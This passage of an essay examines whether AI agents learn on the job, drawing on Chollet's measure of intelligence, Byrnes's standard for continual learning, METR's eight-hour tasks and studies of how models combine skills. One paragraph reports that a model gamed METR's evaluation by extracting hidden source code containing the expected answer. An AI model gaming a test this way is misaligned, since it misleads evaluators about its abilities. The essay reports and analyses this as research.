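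Some people in the debate over language models doubt that changing the space is a distinct activity. One of them argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very clever people can handle more complexity at once, search more efficiently and have better building blocks, including blocks for making more blocks. That may be right, but even if all thought is combination, a sceptic can still ask whether an agent makes new building blocks that it can go on using.

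Boden's list is also incomplete, because it is about producing ideas and most learning is taking in ideas that other people had first. The programmer absorbed the idea of records with two dates from the codebase rather than inventing it, and it changed how they think about data. That seems like a clear case of learning with hardly any creativity.

### Allowing for what the learner already knew

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the learner's starting point part of his definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he objects to judging AI systems by their skill, because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form:

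intelligence = average over tasks of [ value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

- **Value** is how much the person doing the measuring cares about the task.
- **Skill** is the level of performance on new cases that the learner has to reach.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the learner's starting state already supplies.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information the learner gets from practice, again as a share of the solution. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing, but a slow learner that needs telling twice has the information counted twice.
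- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution still missing from the learner's starting state and the simplest program that would handle all the practice cases.

Chollet's full formula also weights each course of practice a learner might go through by its probability. Courses that don't lead to enough skill contribute nothing.

The "solution" is the shortest computer program that does the task well enough, and Chollet measures the shares by program length. Write H(S) for the length of the shortest description of that program, and H(S | L) for the length of the shortest description that can also draw on the learner's starting state L. Then:

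priors = (H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S)

Suppose the shortest program for using the wholesaler's language takes 1,000 bits. The programmer's existing knowledge leaves 400 of these to find, so their priors are 0.6. The agent knows about bitemporal data and has only 100 bits to find, so its priors are 0.9. Generalisation difficulty can't be larger than the part the priors leave out, which is 0.4 for the programmer and 0.1 for the agent. Suppose also that practice covers half of this part in each case, so the generalisation difficulties are 0.2 and 0.05, and that each learner takes in all its missing information exactly once. Priors and experience then add up to 1 for both. If value and skill are equal, the task contributes 0.2 to the programmer's score and 0.05 to the agent's, a fourfold difference even though their reports were equally good.

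Byrnes's reader of 2 billion lines is the extreme case. With priors close to 1, the generalisation difficulty is close to 0, and the task adds almost nothing to the reader's score however well they do it. Chollet's definition therefore supports Byrnes's point that success at a task isn't evidence of learning if the learner already had the solution. But the definition also treats learning as a matter of degree, and the agent did find the 100 bits it needed.

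Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real agent, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a task. Chollet presents the definition as a useful guide and says that others may be valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the paper, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence. In practice, Chollet tries to hold the priors fixed by making ARC puzzles that assume only what he thinks humans are born knowing about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. This can't work for programming, because all programming knowledge is acquired.

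Applying his definition also requires deciding what counts as the learner. Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen set of abilities with some working memory. In one of his examples, a neural network's training algorithm is the learning system and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, pretraining and reinforcement learning did the learning, and the agent at the wholesaler is their frozen product using its working memory. But one could equally count the model, its scaffold and its files together as the learner, because that larger system changes its state in response to feedback, as Chollet requires. He calls the separation a conceptual device, and it doesn't determine which of these to treat as the learner.

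### Byrnes's standard, and a much lower one

Byrnes bases his standard for "real" continual learning on the human brain and on programs such as AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He lists three marks of such learning. It produces new ways of thinking about the world, not only new information. It is open-ended, so a learner can start from nothing and become an expert. It also lets the learner work out things that nothing in its surroundings demonstrates. For example, AlphaZero found good moves without seeing an expert play.

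The programmer's day doesn't meet this standard very well. They gained a new way of thinking about records, which at least partly meets the first mark. But a single day can't show whether their learning is open-ended, and they had plenty of examples to copy because the codebase was full of working queries. Byrnes can reasonably answer that the programmer has all three capacities, even if they didn't need them that day. But this means his marks distinguish kinds of learner and can't settle whether someone learned anything in a given eight hours.

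A commenter on Byrnes's essay imagined a person who can learn only by imitation, but does so very quickly. After spending one day with a blacksmith and the next with a violin maker, this person makes a metal violin without help. The commenter thought this should count as true continual learning, even though the person never discovers a technique for themselves. Most people would say that the person learned something on both days. Byrnes's third mark seems right for judging whether AI systems could build a new science, but much too strict for judging whether an agent learned its way around a codebase.

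Another commenter wanted a far lower bar, under which a system continues to learn if it can keep acquiring new knowledge and skills by any means. An agent that records a user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up when it comes up later would meet that bar. The commenter argued that Byrnes gives no good reason for caring more about knowledge in synapses than knowledge on paper, and pointed out that textbooks explain how facts fit together rather than just listing them.

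Byrnes answered that the database example is definitely not "real" continual learning, but he had no opinion on whether to call it continual learning. He said that looking things up doesn't increase what anyone understands, whereas humans have increased their understanding enormously over the centuries. A third participant added that new data change a continual learner's existing abilities, while consulting a database leaves a model's abilities unchanged.

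The low bar is too low, because a phone's address book also acquires new information whenever someone adds a number. The commenter's definition works better if it requires new "skills". An address book can only display or dial the numbers it stores. The agent that has written "bitemporal" in its notes can write correct queries for questions nobody had asked before, which it couldn't do that morning. Its weights haven't changed, so the third participant is right about the model, but the model together with its notes can do more than it could before.

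### Four working criteria

Each of these lines either counts an address book as a learner or excludes what a person learns in an ordinary working day. Checking several signs of learning separately is more useful for judging a single task.

**Change that persists.** The programmer will still know the language next week. So will the agent if its notes are kept, but a fresh copy of the model without them must start over. Anyone who considers only the model to be the learner will say nothing persisted.

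A model that needs fewer attempts for its tenth query than for its first has improved in some way, which may be a sign of learning. But the model may only be copying an earlier query and changing the date, which also saves effort.

Testing transfer to new problems catches the copying. One could show each of them a report that gives two different totals for the same day and ask what went wrong, without mentioning dates. Somebody who understands the language should suspect that the report mixed two "known" dates.

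A new concept can be evidence of learning if it shortens later descriptions. Before the afternoon, the programmer needed a list of rules: count what arrived by 1 March, leave out anything entered after 5 March, and use the old value where someone later corrected an entry. Once they have the idea of two dates, one line replaces the list and covers cases the list missed. This test borrows Chollet's use of description length, though he warns that the shortest summary of past cases can be a poor guide to future ones, because it may leave out something that matters later. A shorter description is therefore good evidence of learning only if it also works on new cases.

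| Criterion | Programmer | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change that persists | Yes | In the notes, yes; in the model, no |
| Falling cost on repetition | Yes | Yes within the session; later only with the notes |
| Transfer to new problems | Yes, if they can diagnose the faulty report | Yes on the same test, but pretraining may have supplied most of the ability |
| New concept that shortens later descriptions | Yes, the idea of two dates | No, it already had the idea and only found out that it applied here |

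The last row would change with a different programmer, even if the codebase, the task and the finished reports stayed the same. Someone who had worked with bitemporal databases for ten years would recognise the arrangement at once, as the agent did, and would learn little more than a keyword. They would also have less room to speed up, because they would be fast from the start. The persistence row is the only one that would hardly change, since even the expert would remember the keyword afterwards.

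It could change for the agent too. If the wholesaler's language were built around an idea that no one had published, the agent would have nothing in its weights to match it to, and a "yes" in the last row would be much harder to explain as retrieval. To help tell these situations apart, one could describe the clerk's mistake to the agent before the day begins, without showing it the codebase, and ask it to design a database that can report both the 400 and the 40. If the agent immediately proposes two dates for every record, it didn't get the idea from the wholesaler.

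## What eight-hour software tasks ask of the one who does them

In his argument about the hundred-year reader, Byrnes claims without checking that METR's eight-hour tasks require only familiar techniques in new arrangements. Whether he is right depends on what the tasks contain and why people need eight hours for them.

### The long end of the suite

The suite that METR has used since January 2026 has 228 tasks from three sources. The largest, HCAST, supplies 157 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR wrote another 66, which take only seconds each, to measure very weak early models. The last five are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, and METR rates each at exactly eight hours.

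METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its suite, up from 14 in the original. It doesn't separately count tasks of 16 hours or more, but there are presumably few, because the suite has no tasks over 30 hours and METR distrusts its own results above 16 hours.

Only five of the 31 long tasks have measured human times. These may be the five RE-Bench problems, since the number matches. If so, their eight-hour length is a limit METR set, because it gave people a fixed eight hours on each problem and used their average score as the pass mark. The lengths of the other 26 tasks are estimates. In a March analysis, METR judged that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value, so an "eight-hour" task could easily take two hours or most of a working week. The longest tasks are also the most likely to have overestimated lengths, because the largest values in a noisy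 set are usually too high.

People often fail these tasks too. Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors' success rate on the longer tasks was often below half, and that their time horizon, calculated as if they were AI models, was about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this time horizon is far too low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on.

### Three eight-hour tasks

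Kwa and colleagues describe each task in a sentence or two, so separating what a solver already knows from what they find out during the task involves some guesswork. Here is a plausible division for three of the tasks.

| Task | What the solver must already know | What the solver must find out | What the solver must keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a trading simulation up to 30 times faster on a graphics processor | Python, CUDA (a system for programming graphics processors), how parallel code goes wrong | How this simulation stores trades, which steps depend on earlier ones, where the time goes | What the original program outputs, which changes broke it |
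| Repair a language model after someone has scrambled its embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token | How models use embeddings, how to retrain one | What the damage looks like, how much each repair restores | Which repairs helped and by how much |
| Predict the best model size and length of training for a run 50 times larger than any experiment allowed | Published work on how loss depends on size and training, how to fit a curve | The loss of each small run | The settings and result of every run, the curve they seem to follow |

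The second column is all published material, but nobody could fill in the third in advance, however much code they had read. The prediction task comes closest to research, because the answer for that particular model may not be written down anywhere, but the method is standard: train several small models, fit a curve and extend it. None of the three tasks obviously needs an idea that a well-read solver would lack, so Byrnes seems to be right about the concepts they require. His claim that they require no learning still depends on not counting the third column as learning.

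The tasks are also tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as scarce resources, mistakes that can't be undone and surroundings that change on their own. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while they would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. Success fell by about 8 percentage points with each extra point. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That may be too harsh, but a model does have less to find out when it works on a tidy task.

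Some HCAST tasks are entirely about finding something out. In two groups of them, the solver has to guess a hidden function, with a penalty for each probe. Earlier reading doesn't supply the answer. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues listed these among the hardest tasks for models relative to the tasks' length. A year later, in METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt at one such task, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded 83% of the time. One task is very little evidence, and a model might succeed by trying familiar formulas in a sensible order. Still, the newer model was much better at using the results of its own probes, which is hard to explain by its having read more code.

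The early 2025 models were poor at looking up information, even when it was easy to get. In one task, the instructions said that a file on disk documented the interface they had to use. The models typically guessed at the interface first and opened the file only after an error.

### Whose eight hours?

METR gives its human testers the same instructions as the agents, and it describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could finish in two hours. This makes the comparison fairer, since the agent is also new to the project. But a newcomer spends time on things that an insider wouldn't, and a model may not need that time either.

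Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts. Although METR designs its tasks to need little background, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of connecting to a program on another machine). On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took up a large part of the time. A model that has port forwarding in its weights doesn't need to spend time reminding itself how to do it. If the same share held for long tasks, people would spend at least two hours of an eight-hour task on such reminders.

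The share can be much larger in a working codebase. One issue in METR's own code was an error caused by a missing folder, which a maintainer fixed in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. The contractors asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and experiments) and "what is bootstrapping again?" The models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, consistently knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider codebase. Another issue involved adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed less than 5 minutes and a contractor 93, and the models failed in all of about 30 attempts.

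So these models already had most of the general knowledge that Byrnes gives his reader, and they failed because they lacked local knowledge. The time a task took newcomers also predicted the models' success better than the time it took maintainers. That makes sense if the agents, like the contractors, first had to find their way around the codebase.

### How far agents have got

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

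Raw counts are easier to interpret than the fitted curve here. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, whose writer works at METR, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes and four reliably. METR's count of 31 is consistent with this because it includes tasks of exactly eight hours. Five of the twelve additional tasks are RE-Bench problems, which are labeled exactly eight hours. The other seven may be too, since people tend to estimate in round numbers, or the writer may not have counted them as software engineering.

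Some of the model's successes were on tasks that METR has published. It repaired the scrambled language model in every attempt and passed the prediction task 86% of the time, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded half the time on the first and a quarter of the time on the second. Without the public tasks, the model's horizon falls to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can move the result.

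In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is where its warning about the suite begins. By June the measurement had stopped working for a different reason. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested in its usual set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success. METR stands by none of these numbers. (Extracting the answer also requires finding out something new about one's surroundings, though not what METR wanted to measure.)

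*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information on METR's November update. According to that report, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand and doesn't cover how much of the week is spent finding things out. The update also included work that needs judgment, in which models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful.

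Training on similar tasks may explain part of the progress. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from late 2025, notes that most HCAST tasks of roughly two to three hours are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, and that OpenAI openly trains its models for such work. The critique covers tasks of one to four hours, of which the original suite had only 14. One of METR's researchers disagreed with parts of the critique but agreed that the number and choice of tasks are among the measure's main weaknesses. If a model has trained on hundreds of similar contests, it has less to learn during the next one.

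### Getting further by making fewer slips

Horizons could also grow with no learning during the task at all. Suppose a task consists of n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole attempt. Its chance of finishing is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. To find the length that it completes half the time, set this equal to one half and take logarithms:

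pⁿ = 0.5, so n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If any mistake fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. Cutting errors tenfold therefore lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long, though its accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point. If a step stands for a minute of human work, an agent with a one-hour horizon makes a mistake about once in 87 steps. An eight-hour horizon requires a rate of about one in 690, which an agent could reach without learning anything during the task.

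Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and then test how well models carry out long tasks when the plan, the knowledge and the rules are all in the context window from the start. The window includes a small dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

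Most of the models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, which had to answer without a chain of thought, went wrong in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half the attempts to fail, so accuracy must have fallen during the task. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task didn't require their additional knowledge.

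To find out why the models' accuracy fell over repeated turns, when people usually improve with practice, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a record full of correct answers, the models did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, presumably because pretraining had taught them to continue a text the way it began. Increasing the models' size didn't fix this.

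Versions of Qwen3 trained by RL to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 held up even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL makes a model aim at success rather than at a likely continuation. They also found that these models worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers. Reasoning also helped models do more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up the values of 2,176 words at once with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly could manage no more than six.

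There was nothing to learn in this task, so a large gain in task length doesn't have to involve learning. The result supports Byrnes only to the extent that METR's tasks resemble keeping a running total, and they differ from that in several ways.

An agent that writes code can notice a mistake and undo it. When a test fails, the agent loses a few steps rather than the whole attempt, so the formula makes long tasks look harder than they are. Recovering from mistakes was one of the main improvements that Kwa and colleagues saw in newer models. Recovery often requires finding out what went wrong, so it raises the question of learning, which the formula leaves out.

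The failures in METR's results also don't look like random slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time, but it passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks and failed every attempt at another third. If each attempt were a coin toss, it would pass all six attempts at only one task in 64. Something about each task other than its length decided the outcome. The formula also predicts that a 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but for real agents it was four to six times. A mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't would produce a gap like that. The unsuitable tasks might need knowledge the model lacks or information it fails to look for, and we can't tell which from the success rates.

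### Code that fits the project

Code can pass its tests even if the programmer has learned little about the project. METR's *Research Update* evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on issues from two mature software projects, one with 8 million lines of code. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, about as often as its one-hour time horizon would suggest, but it satisfied none of the reviewers.

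METR's reviewers then read 15 of the submissions. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault. The four that passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation or formatting below the project's standards. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes, on average, to make each of the four acceptable.

One issue was a request for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The maintainer's version calls a ready-made function to count the characters. The agent wrote its own routine to find where each character ends, and added three input checks that the maintainer had left out. Both are recognisable ways to write such a function, and a programmer can't tell which one a project's maintainers prefer without looking at the project's other functions.

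The agent could have found what it needed, since METR checked that the issues required no private information and both projects discuss their work in public. An experienced programmer new to the project would probably have opened a few neighbouring files and followed their conventions. This therefore tests learning on the job better than a score from hidden tests does, and the model did badly. But training could also explain the failure. RL had rewarded models for passing tests, but perhaps not for writing documentation, and a reminder in the instructions might have fixed much of the problem. METR also used a basic scaffold and warned that its results don't set an upper limit on performance, and the model is now long out of date.

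More recently, the technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of agents. The tasks agents can complete at these companies are far shorter than the trend implies. The 80% success horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work.

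Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. If OpenAI uses the time its own researchers would need, its figures are for people who already know the code. An agent would be new to the code in both OpenAI's and METR's tasks, but only METR's figures would include the extra time a newcomer needs. METR's contractors took at least five times as long as insiders on very short fixes, though the ratio is probably smaller for a day's work. Even if it were only three, a six-hour task at OpenAI would be an 18-hour task on METR's scale. An agent could therefore do well on METR's eight-hour tasks and badly on OpenAI's.

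How much this matters depends on whether someone can give the agent the background knowledge that insiders have. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, ezyang expects METR's trend to break when a task needs more of this knowledge than a scaffold can supply during the task. People gain some of it only by releasing software to users.

### Very long tasks with the answer supplied

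Some much longer jobs need less background knowledge than a day's work at a company. Planned Obsolescence mentions agents that have written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) and ported a huge game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. The writer thinks agents already had a horizon of over a hundred hours on work this precisely specified, when METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours.

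In July 2026, AI agents reportedly ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, in 11 days. The job came to 535,496 lines, which would take someone translating 500 lines every working day more than four years.

Porting a program means rewriting it in another programming language while keeping its behaviour the same. An agent can settle almost any question about what the new program should do, such as what happens when a file is missing, by running the old one instead of asking a colleague or guessing what users want. It can often check its work against existing tests too. If both languages are common in the training data, most of the work is translation between things the model knows well. A port fits Byrnes's description better than any other long task in this debate.

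A port also divides easily into parts. Planned Obsolescence points out that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to share among several people, because every action depends on the last. The parts of an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting one another. A month's work usually splits into pieces that people can do in parallel, and a project of several years almost always does. An agent that translates one file at a time may never need to hold more than a small part of the project in its context window. METR doesn't count a thousand separate maths problems as a long task, and by that rule much of a port may be a short task that the agents repeated thousands of times.

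The pieces still have to fit together. When the old language allows something the new one forbids, the agents have to choose a replacement and use it in every affected file. These decisions aren't in the old program or in any training data, so the agents have to write them down and follow them for the rest of the job.

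## How far combining known skills can reach

Byrnes treats recombination as the easy part of software work, because someone who already has the concepts only needs to put them together. Experiments on language models have had more mixed results. Models can combine skills in ways that almost certainly don't appear in their training text, but they sometimes fail to connect two facts that they can recall separately.

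### Counting combinations

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together pieces of text they have seen. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2021) compared the output of several early models with everything in their training data. It found that 74% of Transformer-XL's sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness", though it also occasionally repeated passages of more than 1,000 words. Even these weak models could arrange familiar words in new ways, but this doesn't show that a model can combine ideas.

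In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text calls for a random handful of skills, and that a model's avoidable loss reflects its failures to apply them. For example, if a text says a councillor refused some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", a model that can't work out who "they" are will have a higher loss on the text that follows. Making the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss. On these assumptions, Arora and Goyal prove that the ability to combine skills improves almost as fast as the individual skills do.

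As a rough estimate, a model that misapplies each skill with a small probability e will fail on a text that needs k skills with probability k × e. Halving e therefore lets it handle twice as many skills at the same failure rate.

The number of possible skill combinations grows much faster than any training text could. Ten thousand skills can be combined into more than 400 trillion sets of four. If a model can handle even a tenth of these sets, it must handle many that were not in its training text. The theory doesn't show that real models can do this, because it assumes that language is built from random sets of skills.

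In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models combine skills. They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and gardening. For each question, they randomly drew k skills and one topic. The model had to write a sensible text on the topic that used all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences.

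One question asked for a text about duelling that included a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism (reasoning from what is true of most members of a group) and everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who says his victory is as certain as an object's fall to the ground. He says he must be nimble, because most duellists of his reputation are, and that only uneven ground could defeat him. When the researchers took the four-skill test themselves, they needed more than seven minutes per question on average.

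There are C(N, k) × T possible questions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N. For five skills:

C(101, 5) = (101 × 100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 79,208,745

With 100 topics, this makes about 7.9 billion combinations.

### Why recall can't explain the scores

A model that only repeated examples could succeed on a random combination only if its training text happened to contain it. Its success rate therefore couldn't be higher than the share of combinations in the text. The 7.9 billion doesn't settle the matter alone, because a large training collection may have 50 billion sentences, enough for several examples of every combination. The skills and topics also have to be rare. Yu and colleagues estimate the average number of examples per combination as at most

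p_s^k × p_t × L

Here p_s is the average frequency of a skill (at most 0.0144, excluding the 17 most common skills), p_t is the average frequency of a topic (at most 0.0022), and L is the number of sentences (at most 50 billion). For k = 5, the formula gives an upper limit of about 7% on the share of combinations the text can contain.

The table compares this limit with GPT-4's results. The hardest version of the test leaves out the common skills and gives no credit for a skill if the text names it.

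| Skills combined | GPT-4, standard version | GPT-4, hardest version | Most that recall could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 7% |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.1% |

With four skills, the training text could contain every combination several times, so the argument needs at least five. Even at five, it is shaky. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 combinations for each k and counted the best of three attempts. If the hardest version simply drops the combinations that include a common skill, about 40 of the 100 remain at k = 5, and GPT-4's score of 12% amounts to about five successes. GPT-4's training text is also secret, so the estimate relies on RedPajama, a public collection. A text three times as large would raise the limit to 20%, well above GPT-4's score.

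The result for six skills is much safer, although it probably rests on only two or three successes. The formula assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues could check only for pairs. Real texts may well combine certain skills more often than the formula assumes, but recall could explain the score only if the limit were about 80 times too low. GPT-4 was the only 2023 model for which they found evidence of more than recall.

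### New combinations of old skills

Even a perfect score on Skill-Mix wouldn't show that a model had acquired a new skill, because the model has presumably read about every skill on the list, and the prompt defines each one and gives an example. Byrnes could fairly cite the test to support his view, since it shows a model producing something new without needing to learn anything on the spot.

It is hard to say what recombining known skills could not achieve. A processor can carry out a limited set of simple instructions, and every program is an arrangement of them. A person can learn how the chess pieces move in an afternoon, and every game they play afterwards is a sequence of those moves, but becoming a grandmaster still requires learning much more. Whether known parts are enough depends on how large the parts are and on how someone finds the right arrangement.

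Trial and error is impractical for finding the right sequence of techniques for a long job. If a programmer knows 100 techniques and a job takes ten steps, there are 100¹⁰ possible sequences, and trying them all at a thousand a second would take about three billion years. Skill-Mix avoids most of this problem because its prompt names the skills to use, whereas a programmer with a failing test has to work out which techniques to use.

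### When a model knows the parts but can't combine them

In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task and its parts. The model gets a row of short strings, such as "ab xy ab4fq wv7ql". It has to start at "ab" and output the string to its right, "xy". Then it has to find another string that begins with the last two characters of "ab", which is "ab4fq", and output the string to the right of that, "wv7ql". It stops there because no string begins with "fq".

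The task needs three operations: finding the string to the left, finding a match and finding the string to the right. The model has to look left because its latest output is always the right-hand neighbour of the string it was following. Thomm and colleagues also gave the model four simpler exercises that together use all three operations. The model copied a row, copied a row backwards, followed the matches, or followed the matches and wrote out both the matching strings and their neighbours.

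The model learned all four exercises perfectly, but it needed about a million examples to learn the main task, roughly ten times as many as for the exercises combined. A model trained only on the main task did about as well, so practising the exercises hardly helped. A simple search program with the three operations built in learned the task from a single example. Thomm and colleagues found the same pattern in three other tasks, including long multiplication, and suspect that the model learned each combined task from scratch instead of reusing the parts.

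This model had only 150 million weights and had never seen ordinary text, so it had no general experience of putting instructions together. GPT-4 and Gemini were also unreliable when Thomm and colleagues gave them descriptions of the tasks and worked examples, but those models are now old. The fourth exercise is more informative because it is almost the same as the main task, except that the model writes down the string it is following. The small model learned it far more easily, so much of the main task's difficulty seems to lie in doing the middle step without writing it down.

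Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, studied middle steps that models with ordinary pretraining take without writing them out. They made up facts about fictional people, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on these facts and then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training also included similar questions and answers about other couples, so the models had practice with the format.

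The models knew the separate facts. They usually answered correctly if they could first write that Russ is married to Hay, but without writing this down they did no better than chance.

Layer order is one possible reason, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. A forward pass goes through the layers in order, so if the model has stored Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, it identifies Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if facts were stored in random layers, they would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced one small model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

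Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, based on small models they trained from scratch. Every model was trained on all the facts individually, but only some facts also appeared in two-step questions. The models learned to answer new two-step questions if the *second* fact had appeared in other two-step questions during training. If that fact had appeared only on its own, they failed however long the training went on.

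When a model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers look up the answer and its upper layers turn that answer into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the person who links the two facts, and the upper layers then have to look up something about that person. They have not been trained to do this with facts that appeared only on their own in the training data. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by training the upper layers on the missing facts in the model's internal format, which substantially improved its answers even though this extra training contained no two-step questions. Running the text through the same layers twice also worked, because the lower layers could then do the second lookup.

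Writing down the middle step presumably works for a similar reason, because the next forward pass starts again at the bottom layer with the name in the text. Agents routinely do this in their chain of thought, so they can often avoid the problem. Balesni and colleagues also found that models could combine two made-up facts without writing out the steps if both facts were in the same prompt. An agent that has read a file and an error message has both in its context window, so it is better placed to combine them than a model trained on two facts in separate documents. The risk of failure is higher when both facts are in the weights and nothing prompts the agent to write down the first.

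### When writing out the steps isn't enough

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could write out their reasoning. Each question requires one choice based on everyday knowledge and one simple calculation. For example, a lab can prepare up to 140 viral or 200 bacterial samples a day, and the model must work out how many days it took to prepare 4,200 samples for work on a flu vaccine. Flu is caused by a virus, so the answer is 4,200 / 140 = 30. A model that uses the bacterial rate gets 21.

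The researchers also asked about the two steps separately. On average, 16 representative models got both steps right 80% of the time but answered only 51% of the combined questions correctly. People without special training got both steps right 79% of the time and the combined question right 83% of the time. Models trained to reason had as large a gap as the others.

The gap almost disappeared when both steps were of the same kind. It was under one percentage point on a set of two-step arithmetic problems. Alazraki and colleagues found signs that questions mixing everyday knowledge with arithmetic are rarer in training data. They also examined the internal activity of two small models. In one, the neurons that mattered for the combined questions overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic step, but by only 3% with those for the everyday knowledge. The models knew that flu is a virus but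 didn't use that knowledge when they needed it, perhaps because they recognised a maths problem and handled it as one, without noticing that it first required a choice.

Asking the models to break each question into smaller ones reduced the average gap only from 29 to 27 points, according to the preprint version of the study by Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025). In their preliminary test of models from OpenAI and Google, one model scored 94% and 98% on the separate steps but 67% on the combination.

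All these models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, which might answer nearly every question correctly, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The comparison between kinds of question is likely to stay useful longer, because it suggests that models combine skills well when they have practiced similar combinations in training.

Showing a model examples of the skills it needs can even worsen its performance. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) put examples of simple tasks in the prompt and then gave models a task that combined them. The models sometimes did worse with the examples because they had trouble recognising which skill to use at each step. Matching each example to the step it illustrated improved their performance.

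### Choosing and ordering as a learned skill

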